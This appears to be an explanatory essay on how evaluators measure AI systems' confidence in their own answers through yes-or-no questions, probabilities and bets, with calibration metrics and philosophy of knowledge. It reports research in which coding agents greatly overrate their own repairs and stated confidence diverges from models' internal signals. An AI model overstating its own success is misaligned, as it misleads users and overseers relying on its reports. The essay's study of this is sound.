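# Measuring AI systems' confidence in their own reliability by claims to know, probabilities and bets

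## What an evaluator asks when asking an AI system how sure it is

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones. Anyone deciding how far to rely on such a system, whether a developer testing it before release, a hospital thinking of buying it or a student with a question, would therefore like to know how likely each answer is to be right. Test results give an average, which is little help to the student who wants to know about one particular answer. So evaluators also ask the system itself how likely its answer is to be right, and since about 2022 researchers have published many experiments on the replies.

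An evaluator can ask an AI system how sure it is in several ways. Suppose a model answers "Chicago" when asked which city the actor David Soul comes from. The question is from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions that many of these experiments use. The evaluator can ask "Do you know?" and get a yes or a no. She can ask "How probable is it that your answer is right?" and get a number. Or she can offer a bet and see whether the model takes it. For example, the model might win $1 if Chicago is right and lose $4 if it is wrong.

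Researchers have tried all three. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked the yes-or-no question in a separate conversation, so that no model could see its own answer. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a multiple-choice answer and a probability from 0 to 100 in the same reply. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) came closest to a bet by letting models accept or decline programming contracts that paid $1 for working code and cost $1 for a failure.

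A yes-or-no question doesn't specify how sure a system must be to answer yes. Asking for a probability avoids this problem. A bet gives the evaluator less information than a stated probability, but it doesn't require the system to report its confidence. Suppose a bettor assigns probability p to being right, and wins W if right and loses L if wrong. The bettor expects to gain if pW is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently if p is above L/(W + L). This break-even threshold is 0.8 for the Chicago bet and 0.5 for the contracts. A system that takes the bet has acted as if its probability were above the threshold, provided that its choices depend only on expected winnings, which is a large assumption.

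### What the number is about

"How sure are you?" also doesn't specify what the system should judge: the answer it has just given, its ability to answer the question at all, or its success at a longer task.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two probabilities, and later papers still use its labels for them. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct. To get it, the researchers show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read off the probability that the model assigns to "true". P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer the question correctly, judged before any answer is proposed. A language model picks its words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question, so Kadavath and colleagues could check P(IK) by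 drawing 30 answers per question and counting the correct ones. If 20 of the 30 are right, an accurate P(IK) is two-thirds. For the same question, the model could reasonably give a P(True) of 0.95 to the answer "Chicago" and 0.05 to "Boston".

The number of correct answers is only a rough measure of what a model knows. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 (one that has divisors besides 1 and itself) will be right about three times in four even if it picks numbers at random. Kadavath and colleagues credit this example to the researcher Owain Evans.

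Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extend the series to P(IS), for "I succeed", the probability that an AI agent (a model that works through many steps with software tools) completes a whole task. They used 100 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, which typically call for changes to several files. Success on these tasks takes more than knowledge, because an agent can know every fact a repair needs and still break something while making it. The estimates were far too high. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex that reviewed finished repairs gave them a 73% chance of working on average, but 35% worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

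An estimate of success made before any attempt concerns the system's ability, while one made after a repair exists concerns that repair and is closer to P(True). In their single-step tasks, Barkan and colleagues turned off the hidden reasoning of models that reason before replying, because such a model could solve the whole problem before predicting that it would succeed. Seeing the finished work does not reliably improve the estimate. All three of Kaddour and colleagues' models separated successes from failures slightly better before seeing a repair than after, though with 100 tasks none of the individual differences was statistically significant. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) compared nine models' confidence before and after solving a different set of 100 problems. Higher confidence at either point generally went with higher accuracy, with exceptions for some models.

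A probability about the world is different from a probability that the model's answer is right. A model that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.5 may be an excellent forecaster on a day when nobody could do better, so the 0.5 isn't a sign that the model is unreliable. The two probabilities are related, though. If the model puts the chance of rain at 0.3 and answers "no rain", the probability that this answer is right has to be 0.7. Kadavath and colleagues therefore treat P(True) as a question about the world, though it concerns a sentence the model wrote, and P(IK) as a question about the model.

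In practice, the numbers are not consistent with this logic. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions, where the four figures should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from roughly 135% to 243% when the prompt attributed the options to the user, and from 198% to 315% when it attributed them to the model. Whether Soul comes from Chicago doesn't depend on who suggested it, so such a number partly reflects something other than the evidence about Soul.

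### Credence, odds, calibration and discrimination

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Whether language models have credences is contested. An evaluator receives stated confidence, which is the number or phrase a model outputs when asked how sure it is. Odds express the same quantity as the ratio of the probability that something is true to the probability that it is false, so 0.8 is 4 to 1, 0.95 is 19 to 1 and 0.99 is 99 to 1. Odds are useful near the top of the scale, where percentages look alike even though going from 95% to 99% cuts the chance of error from one in 20 to one in 100. They also give the stakes of a fair bet. At a credence of 0.8, risking $4 to win $1 breaks even on average.

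Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) adopts a version in which a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p, a proportion p of the answers it gives with confidence p are right. Because calibration is a property of a set of answers, a single wrong answer at 0.8 is very little evidence of miscalibration, while 50 wrong answers out of 100 at 0.8 are considerable evidence.

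No real test has enough answers at each exact value, so researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\right|$$

Here n is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, conf_b their average stated confidence and acc_b the share of them that are right. A perfect score is zero. The choice of bins matters because errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose half the answers in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7 have a stated confidence of 0.62 and are right 72% of the time, and the other half have a stated confidence of 0.68 and are right 58% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though both stated confidences are off by 10 percentage points. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers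 in each of ten bins, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width. ECE figures from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

Even perfect calibration can be of very little use. Two models might each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. Model A assigns a probability of 0.7 to every answer, while Model B assigns 0.95 to 600 of its answers and 0.325 to the other 400.

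| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| B | 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| B | 0.325 | 400 | 130 | 270 |

In every row the share of right answers equals the stated confidence, so both models have an ECE of zero. But Model A's stated confidence gives its user no information about any particular answer beyond the overall test score. Model B's user can act on the 600 confident answers and look up the rest. Those 600 answers include 30 errors, while 600 of Model A's answers would include about 180. If a right answer is worth $1 to a user and acting on a wrong one costs her $4, she should ignore Model A, because she would lose an average of 50 cents on each answer she acted on. She would gain $450 by acting on Model B's 600 confident answers.

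Model B has discrimination, which Model A lacks. Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the psychologists' term for it, metacognitive sensitivity. The common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Model A scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and Model B scores about 0.86. Some measures reward both calibration and discrimination. One is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and Model A gets 0.21 and Model B 0.12.

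Models very like A exist. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4, when prompted to reason step by step through school arithmetic problems, got 93.6% of them right and attached 100% confidence to every answer. Its ECE was 0.064, close to ideal, but its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The yes-or-no question can mislead in the same way. In Park and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash claimed to know the answer to 96% of the trivia questions, and its claims matched the outcome 90.7% of the time. But it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so always saying "yes" would have matched more often. The same is true of GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Claude said "no", its separate answer was still right 82% of the time.

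Of the two faults, miscalibration is much easier to repair. With enough past outcomes, an evaluator can find that a model is right 60% of the time when it says "90%", and relabel those answers as 60%. Kaddour and colleagues tried this with the GPT-5.2-Codex reviews, fitting a curve from stated to actual success rates, and the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But a curve that only shifts or stretches the scale doesn't change the ranking of the answers. The AUROC of those reviews was 0.58, so the repair produced something close to another Model A.

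### Early work, 2022 to 2023

Research on calibration in machine learning predates chatbots and mostly dealt with the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs. The study by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic belongs to that tradition. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as long as the prompt listed the options by letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. For P(IK), they trained an extra output on trivia questions. It discriminated well on new trivia (an AUROC of 0.86) but poorly on a story-completion task outside its training (0.61). Adding that task and two others to the training raised the story-completion figure to 0.85.

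Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words because they thought output probabilities measure uncertainty over wordings. A claim with many paraphrases can get a low probability in each of them even if the model is confident in the claim. They used about 10,000 arithmetic examples for training and labelled each answer with GPT-3's success rate on that type of problem. On unfamiliar questions with several right answers, the mean squared error of the stated confidence was 0.22, compared with 0.34 for a fixed number chosen on the training data. On multiplication and division, the trained model did no better than the fixed number. The labels may also not fit individual questions, as Lin and colleagues partly concede. For example, 10 × 10 could get a low-confidence label merely because GPT-3 found most two-digit products hard.

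In 2023 researchers turned to models that the public could use. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) examined 20 models and found that they had some ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but much less than humans. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) prompted models for a probability without training them to give one. On TriviaQA, the probabilities given by the model behind ChatGPT had an expected calibration error of 0.068, compared with 0.140 when confidence was measured by how often the model gave an answer under repeated sampling. Asking for two guesses with a probability for each reduced the error to 0.050.

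Xiong and colleagues, writing at about the same time, were more pessimistic. The models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, much as people express confidence, and GPT-4's AUROC averaged 0.63 over eight datasets. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Tian and colleagues mainly claimed that a stated number tends to do better than the model's own output probabilities, which training on human feedback can distort. Their GPT-4 results were also poor on questions built around popular misconceptions, with an ECE of 0.35 for a single stated guess.

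Later work has mostly supported the more pessimistic reading, at least on average. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) summarizes the broad evaluations as showing that models are systematically overconfident, that prompt wording has large effects, and that no method of asking works best everywhere. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

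Individual models vary widely around these averages. On ffrench-Constant and colleagues' 200 private questions, the best two of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each had a Brier score of 0.103, about level with the one human volunteer who sat the test (0.105). Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. That conclusion is less secure, because the top two models' Brier scores are equal to three decimal places and the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination.

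### The positions in dispute

How an evaluator should proceed depends partly on questions that no benchmark settles. One view is that "does the system know?" is the right question, because people look for knowledge in someone they rely on. Another is that the evaluator should ask for a probability and score it under a rule that gives honest reports the best expected score. Those who distrust both kinds of report prefer to look at bets and other choices. A deflationary view holds that people who disagree about whether a system "knows" something often agree about how likely it is to be right and differ only over the word.

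The most sceptical position is that a language model has no degrees of belief for any of these methods to measure. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates every position by finding that models carry a fairly accurate internal signal of whether they are right, and that this signal is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Experiments can provide evidence on two parts of this dispute: whether a model's choices fit the confidence it states, and whether that confidence draws on anything about the model itself or only on how hard a question looks. The needs of the people relying on the answers are a separate question, and may well differ between a student, a hospital and a developer.

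## How disagreement about knowing can hide agreement about uncertainty

Two people can disagree about whether an AI system knows an answer while agreeing on how likely the answer is to be right, what evidence supports it and how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this a verbal dispute. The best-known example comes from William James, who in 1907 described a man walking round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk also moves round, keeping the trunk between them. The dispute is about whether the man goes round the squirrel, since he passes to the north, east, south and west of it but never gets behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel are at each moment, so they disagree only about what "go round" means.

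In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. Few people can say exactly what they mean by a common word, so he proposes a test that needs no definitions, called the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and its obvious synonyms, then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. The sentence must also bear on the original question, so that agreeing it was true would lead them both to one answer and agreeing it was false would lead them both to the opposite answer. If they find no such sentence, the dispute was wholly verbal. If they find one, the dispute wasn't wholly verbal, and they can argue about that sentence instead.

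If two people disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer, they will probably still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim after they stop using the word "murderer". People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about once they stop saying "planet". They might still disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition, but Chalmers sets such disagreements aside because they bear on Pluto only through what "planet" should mean.

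The test has an exception. Two people might agree on every non-moral fact about an act and still disagree about whether it was right. If they stop using "right", "ought" and every other moral word, they can no longer state their disagreement, but it hasn't obviously gone away. Chalmers thinks that only a few very basic concepts create this exception, and suggests those behind "ought" and "conscious" as examples.

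### Barring the word "know"

Suppose two AI systems have the same evidence that David Soul comes from Chicago, and each has a credence of 0.93 that he does. The lenient system says "I know" whenever its credence is at least 0.9, while the strict one says it only when its credence is at least 0.99. Asked about Soul, the lenient system says that it knows and the strict one says that it doesn't. Taken literally, both replies could be true, because each system is talking about itself. But the two systems are in the same position, so the lenient one should also say that the strict one knows, and the strict one will contradict it.

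We can test whether the systems disagree about more than the word "know" by barring it and offering each of them two bets that Soul's home city is Chicago. The first bet wins $1 or loses $9, so it breaks even at a credence of 0.9. At the systems' shared credence of 0.93, its expected value is a gain of 30 cents. The second wins $1 or loses $19, so it breaks even at 0.95, and its expected value at 0.93 is a loss of 40 cents. If the systems care only about expected winnings, both accept the first bet and decline the second, and they would make the same choices as each other at any other odds. Unless they differ over something besides Soul's home city, their dispute was verbal, because they have no sentence left to disagree about once "know" is barred.

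Two systems can also both claim to know something while differing in how confident they are. Suppose that on another question the lenient system has a credence of 0.91 and the strict system 0.999. Both say "I know", and both accept the $9 bet. But the lenient system declines the $19 bet, on which its expected loss is 80 cents, while the strict system accepts it because its expected gain is 98 cents.

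| System | Says "I know" from | Credence | Reply | Risk $9 to win $1 | Risk $19 to win $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.93 | "I know" | accepts | declines |
| Strict | 0.99 | 0.93 | "I don't know" | accepts | declines |
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.91 | "I know" | accepts | declines |
| Strict | 0.99 | 0.999 | "I know" | accepts | accepts |

Chalmers mentions merely verbal agreement only in passing, but for an evaluator it is probably a worse problem than merely verbal disagreement. Somebody is likely to ask why two systems contradict each other, but nobody has a reason to ask what they mean when both say "I know", even though one allows for a chance of error 90 times as high as the other does.

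Chalmers's "subscript gambit" addresses the objection that one of the thresholds must be right, so the systems disagree about what knowledge is. It replaces "know" with two new words: a system knows₁ something if its credence is at least 0.9, and knows₂ it if its credence is at least 0.99. Both systems agree that at 0.93 they know₁ where Soul comes from but don't know₂ it. They still disagree about which new word matches the English "know". That question may have an answer, in which case one of the systems is wrong about English. Chalmers would still call the dispute verbal, because settling it would teach neither system anything about Soul.

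The example simplifies how people use "know". Nobody can know a false claim, no matter how high their credence, and many people refuse to say that a lottery ticket holder knows their ticket will lose, however many tickets there are. So there may be no credence threshold that matches the ordinary use of the word.

### The bank cases

Some philosophers think that the standard for saying "I know" changes even for a single speaker. Much of their case rests on two stories that Keith DeRose published in 1992, which *Contrastive Knowledge Surveyed* (Schaffer and Knobe, 2012) reproduces. In the low-stakes story, DeRose and his wife drive past their bank on a Friday afternoon, meaning to deposit their pay cheques, and see long queues. They have no pressing need to deposit the money at once. His wife points out that many banks close on Saturdays. He answers that he knows theirs will be open, because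 he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the high-stakes story, they have written a large cheque that will bounce unless their pay reaches the account before Monday. His wife remarks that banks do change their hours and asks whether he knows that theirs will be open. He is just as confident as before, but he answers that he doesn't know and had better go in and make sure.

He should act differently in the two stories because finding the bank closed would cost him much more in one than in the other. Suppose his credence that the bank will be open on Saturday is 0.95 in both, and that queueing now would cost him $10 worth of time. If finding the bank closed would cost him $20, driving home has an expected cost of $1, so he should drive home. If it would cost him $1,000, driving home has an expected cost of $50, so he should queue. To justify driving home, he needs a credence of at least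 0.5 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. He can therefore explain both decisions without using the word "know" or changing his mind about the bank.

Philosophers disagree more about why he should also change his words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007) sets out the competing explanations. Contextualists hold that what a sentence containing "know" expresses depends on the standard in the speaker's context, somewhat as what counts as "flat" depends on who is asking. High stakes raise the standard, so both of DeRose's replies are true and they don't conflict. The stakes-sensitive view, usually called subject-sensitive invariantism, holds that "know" expresses the same thing in both stories, but that whether a person knows depends partly on what is at stake for them. On this view, DeRose knows in the low-stakes story but not in the high-stakes one.

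The two views differ when the speaker is talking about somebody else. In a story by Stewart Cohen, a passenger called Smith looks at his itinerary and says he knows that his flight stops in Chicago. Mary and John, who have an important meeting there, worry about misprints and late changes and agree that Smith doesn't know. A contextualist can say that all three speak truly. On the stakes-sensitive view, whether Smith knows depends on his own interests, so if the stop matters little to him, he knows and Mary and John are wrong. Yet all three could have the same credence that the flight stops in Chicago, and then bets would reveal no disagreement between them.

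Other philosophers doubt that confidence stays the same. Kent Bach suggests that a speaker with a lot at stake is no longer sure enough to believe the claim, so can't credit anyone else with knowing it. Jennifer Nagel points out that people with a lot at stake normally gather more evidence before deciding what to believe, so an observer will tend to see the person in a high-stakes story as either unsure or hasty. If Bach is right about DeRose's stories, the change from "I know" to "I don't know" reflects a real fall in confidence, and an evaluator who asked for a probability would notice it. There are also pragmatic explanations, in which "know" keeps the same meaning but saying "he knows" suggests that nobody needs to check further.

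Chalmers suspects that some of this debate is verbal. A contextualist might say that "know" sometimes refers to an undemanding state that people are often in, and sometimes to a very demanding one that they are never in. A sceptic might say that it always refers to the demanding one. The two may agree about which state anyone is in, in which case any real disagreement must be about something else, such as which state people ought to be in before they act.

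All these explanations assume that people talk in the way DeRose expected, and experiments have given mixed results. The high-stakes version of his story not only raises the stakes but also mentions that the bank might have changed its hours. May, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues separated these two changes in an experiment that Schaffer and Knobe review. They asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that a character knew the bank would be open. The average was 5.33 with low stakes and no mention of changing hours, and 4.60 with high stakes and the mention. Both averages are on the "knows" side of the midpoint. Only the stakes had a statistically significant effect, and it was very small. Rose, Machery and Stich (2019) put bank cases to 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries and found no effect of stakes at any site.

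According to *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, whether experiments find an effect of stakes depends on their method. They rarely find one when they fix the evidence and ask whether a character knows something, but they consistently find one when they ask how much evidence she would need before she knows it. One possible reason is that asking how much evidence someone needs is close to asking how much checking she ought to do, which does depend on the stakes. *The stakes effect* describes the data as inconclusive at best, with some support for each of the rival views. An evaluator therefore can't safely assume that a person's threshold for "I know" moves with the stakes, or that it stays fixed.

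### Apples on an unseen tree

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, has argued that "I don't know" can also hide a usable estimate. In an online conversation in 2006, a correspondent asked him how many apples were on a tree outside that neither of them had seen. He said 10 to 1,000. He added that he would accept a bet at a million dollars to one on there being fewer than 20. He said this meant he had given that possibility a significant probability, whether he admitted it or not. But risking $1 to win $1 million breaks even at a probability of about one in a million, so accepting the bet shows only that his probability was higher than that. Still, he plainly had beliefs about the tree, and someone who answers "I don't know" could have the same range in mind and choose the same bets.

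Yudkowsky concluded that people can say "I don't know" but should never think it. His correspondent replied that saying it is often wiser, because a boss who loses money by acting on an employee's guess will blame the employee. Yudkowsky agreed, but pointed out that saying so then protects the employee without helping the boss, who still has to decide, but without the employee's information. He also acknowledged that "I don't know" may mislead a listener less than a number would if the listener is likely to mistake a guess for knowledge.

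Several readers objected in the comments. One proposed that "I don't know" means that the speaker has nothing worth telling this particular listener. Someone who is 95% confident that a box weighs between 10 and 50 pounds may reasonably say he doesn't know its weight, because that range is too wide for most purposes. If he learns that the listener wants to send the box by a courier with a 70-pound limit, he can say he is 95% confident it is light enough. If her life depends on the delivery, he should tell her where to find the scales. His belief about the weight is the same in all three cases. This is a better account of the phrase than Yudkowsky's, and it means we can infer even less about the speaker's confidence from "I don't know", because whether he says it depends partly on what the listener needs.

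Another reader compared the chance of rolling a six with the chance that there was once life on Mars. Someone might put both at one in six and yet be much more inclined to say "I don't know" about Mars. Yudkowsky answered that the two call for the same bet, but agreed that the probability alone leaves something out. More evidence could change the estimate for Mars a lot, but not the estimate for a fair die. A third reader suggested that traders express this difference in the gap between their buying and selling prices. A trader might pay 23 for a contract that pays 100 if a presidential candidate wins and sell the same contract for 29, but insist on buying at 8 and selling at 44 for a contract on reviving a frozen person by 2040. Others disputed whether a rational trader would leave such a wide gap.

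### What can remain when the word is gone

When the word "know" is barred, a difference in credence is the easiest kind of disagreement to find, because the evaluator can ask both parties for a probability. But she has to make sure that the probabilities concern the same thing. Two systems that each give their own answer a probability of 0.9 disagree sharply if one answered "Chicago" and the other "Boston". If one system puts its chance of answering correctly at 0.9 and another puts its own chance at 0.4, the difference doesn't show that they disagree, because each estimate is about a different system, just as a hungry person and a well-fed one don't disagree when each reports how they feel.

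In *Disagreement, Credences, and Outright Belief*, Palmira gives a definition that explains these cases: two people disagree when the accuracy of one's attitude would make the other's inaccurate. The definition covers both credence and outright belief, which is taking something to be true. An outright belief is accurate if it is true. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the truth, which Palmira measures with the Brier score. Suppose Marc has a credence of 0.6 that it is raining in Barcelona and Lucy has 0.9. If it is raining, they score 0.16 and 0.01. If it isn't, they score 0.36 and 0.81. The scores differ by 0.15 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, but how much Marc and Lucy disagree shouldn't depend on whether it is raining. Palmira therefore takes the square root of each score before subtracting, which gives a degree of disagreement of 0.3 in both cases, the same as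 the difference between the two credences.

That measure is too insensitive near the top of the scale, at least for anyone who has to rely on the answers. The systems with credences of 0.91 and 0.999 differ by only 0.089, less than a third of the gap between Marc and Lucy. But Marc's chance of error is four times Lucy's, while the lenient system's is 90 times the strict one's. Palmira treats credences of 0.25 and 0.26 as a borderline case, in which it is partly a matter of stipulation whether the two people really disagree. Credences of 0.989 and 0.999 also differ by 0.01, but the corresponding odds are about 90 to 1 and 999 to 1.

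Philosophers disagree about how credences relate to outright beliefs. On one popular view, the Lockean thesis, believing something outright means having a credence in it above some threshold. Palmira observes that all disagreements in outright belief would then be disagreements in credence too. With a shared threshold of 0.9, for example, one person believes that it is raining only if her credence is above 0.9, and another believes that it isn't only if his credence in rain is below 0.1, so comparing their credences would reveal the disagreement. The two systems at 0.93 disagree in neither way, because their credences are equal and neither believes that Soul comes from somewhere other than Chicago. The lenient system may have an outright belief that the strict one lacks, but only because its threshold for belief is lower.

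Other philosophers think that outright belief is a separate state from any level of credence. If they are right, two people with a credence of 0.93 in a claim could still differ because one believes it and the other hasn't made up her mind. Asking for their credences would not reveal this difference.

Whether an evaluator can detect a dispute about a claim's truth also depends on whose credences are compared. Suppose two colleagues agree that a system's credence in "Chicago" is 0.93. One thinks Soul does come from Chicago and says that the system knows it. The other has read that he comes from somewhere else and says that the system can't know something false. By the method of elimination, this dispute is real, because the colleagues would agree about whether the system knows if they agreed about where Soul comes from. Recording the colleagues' own credences would reveal their disagreement,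 but recording the system's would not, since both accept that figure. An evaluator's credence should often differ from the system's. For example, somebody who knows how far coding agents overrate their own repairs has no reason to adopt the agents' estimates.

Equal credences can also rest on different evidence. If two systems reach 0.93 from the same documents, pooling their evidence leaves the credence at 0.93. But if each started at even odds and reached 0.93 from evidence independent of the other's, each body of evidence favours the claim by about 13 to 1. Together they favour it by about 177 to 1, a credence of 0.994, and even the strict system would then say "I know". An evaluator who sees only the two credences can't tell these cases apart, so she would have to ask what evidence each system has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Williamson holds that a person's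 evidence is just what that person knows. For anyone who accepts this, talking about evidence reintroduces the barred word "know" under another name, and it is less clear that the dispute about that word was ever merely verbal.

Credences don't reveal disagreement about how bad an error would be. Such disagreement may explain why the lenient and strict systems have different thresholds. A threshold of 0.9 makes sense if a false claim to know does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, and a threshold of 0.99 makes sense if it does 99 times as much. If that is why the systems differ, they will still disagree about how bad it would be to send a user to the wrong city, even when they can't use the word "know". The $9 and $19 bets hide this disagreement because the evaluator has fixed how much a wrong answer loses. She could find it by asking the systems how harmful an error would be,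 or by letting them judge the harm themselves and seeing when they choose to answer.

Chalmers accepts that some verbal disputes matter, such as when a contract or a law depends on the meaning of a word. If a hospital instructs a system to answer only when it knows, then at a credence of 0.93 the lenient system will answer and the strict one will abstain, which may help or harm patients. The hospital can avoid the problem by replacing "when you know" with a minimum credence. To choose that minimum, it has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

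## The case for asking whether a system knows

Suppose someone holds one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets and one winner. The draw has taken place, but she hasn't heard the result. Her credence that the ticket lost should be 0.999999, yet most people would hesitate to say that she knows it lost. Now suppose her morning paper misprints one result in 10,000, and she reads in it that her team won last night. She is 100 times as likely to be wrong about the match as about the ticket, but few people would object if she said she knew the result.

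Philosophers call this the lottery problem. "Know" can't stand for a credence above some threshold, because any threshold low enough to include the match result would also include the lost ticket. But if she does know that the ticket lost, she also knows this about every other losing ticket, because she has the same evidence about each one. If knowing two things separately means knowing them together, she could then combine these pieces of knowledge and know which ticket won without having heard the result.

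Hájek and Lin (2017), in *A Tale of Two Epistemologies*, report a similar objection to the Lockean thesis that outright belief is a credence above a threshold. If it is rational to believe each of two claims, it ought to be rational to believe both together, but the credence in both together can fall below the threshold even when the credence in each is above it. They also mention sensitivity, a condition philosophers have proposed for knowledge, which fits the lottery case well. A belief is sensitive if the person wouldn't hold it if it were false. If the team had lost, the newspaper would almost certainly have reported a defeat and she wouldn't believe in the victory, but if her ticket had won, she would be just as sure that it had lost.

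### Outright belief and assertion

Timothy Williamson denies that knowledge is a high credence. His "knowledge-first" approach goes further, starting from knowledge and explaining belief by reference to it. Most philosophers have instead tried to define knowledge as true belief plus something else.

In *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, Williamson (2020) describes a cautious woman, Lottie, who has one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She believes that her ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing and bets accordingly, but forms no belief about whether it will lose. The ticket then wins. According to Williamson, Lottie wasn't mistaken about anything, since the chance really was 0.9999. She would have been mistaken if her credence had amounted to a belief that the ticket would lose, so a credence of 0.9999 isn't an outright belief.

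Raising the credence to 1 doesn't help. If a fair coin is tossed infinitely many times, the probability that it lands tails at least once is 1. But an endless run of heads is as possible as any other sequence, and each sequence has probability zero. Someone who ruled out every sequence with probability zero would rule out all of them, although one has to occur.

Williamson proposes that believing something outright means being disposed to rely on it as a premise when deciding what to do, as people rely on what they know. Lottie relies on the premise that her ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing, but not on the premise that it will lose. Reasoning from outright beliefs has a practical advantage. Someone who believes "A or B" and then learns "not A" can conclude "B", while someone who gives each of those premises a probability of 0.8 can conclude only that B's probability is between 0.6 and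 0.8.

A defender of the threshold view can reply that Lottie did think her ticket would lose, so she was mistaken after all, though not unreasonable. Everyday English gives this reply some support. Williamson discusses evidence from John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre that "believe" usually expresses something weak. For example, a football fan can name the team he believes will win the league even if he puts its chance below a half. Williamson answers that the word is stronger in other settings. A preacher who tells a congregation to believe that Jesus can save them is asking them to do more than think it likely. An evaluator who asks a model what it "believes" or "thinks" may therefore get only its best guess, while asking "Do you know?" at least makes clear that she wants more.

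Williamson also holds that people should assert only what they know. The evidence for this rule is mostly about which statements sound wrong. It sounds wrong to tell someone without qualification that her lottery ticket lost when your only reason is the odds, and worse to add "but I don't know that it did". "How do you know?" is also a fair response to an unqualified statement, even if the speaker never mentioned knowing. A chatbot that states every answer without qualification would break this rule whenever it was wrong or was right only by luck.

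Bayesians, who work with credences, rarely discuss assertion. Hájek and Lin suggest that Bayesians might say, perhaps facetiously, that the norm for assertion, as for any other act, is to maximize expected utility. For a question-answering system the suggestion is serious, since its developer can weigh the harm of wrong answers against the value of right ones and set the system to answer accordingly. But anyone who accepts this norm still has to explain why the odds seem such a poor reason to tell a lottery ticket holder that she lost.

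Hedging complicates the rule. Williamson distinguishes "Probably she is in Spain", which can be a tentative claim that she is in Spain, from "It is probable that she is in Spain", which is a firm claim about a probability. If she turns out to be in France, the tentative claim was false, but the firm one may have been true. A model that answers "probably Chicago" could be making either kind of claim, so an evaluator has to decide which to score.

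### Blame and bare statistics

Lara Buchak argued in 2014 that outright belief also has a role in blame that credence can't fill. Suppose a phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were sitting. All the owner knows about them is that men steal phones ten times as often as women. Her credence that Jake took it should be about 0.91, but it would be wrong to blame him. If a reliable witness had seen him take it, she could appropriately blame him, even if her credence were no higher. People who are 50% sure a suspect is guilty also don't blame him half as much as they would if they were certain. Buchak concludes that belief and credence respond to different features of the evidence, and that even ideally rational people need both if ordinary ideas about responsibility are right.

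*Statistical resentment* gives a similar example. Learning that 95% of your co-workers badmouth each other doesn't make it appropriate to resent a particular colleague, but a reliable friend's report about that colleague could. An AI system asked who took the phone might answer "Jake, 0.91" and be well calibrated over many such cases. A manager who saw only that figure couldn't tell whether the system had evidence about Jake or only about men.

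### What a single number leaves out

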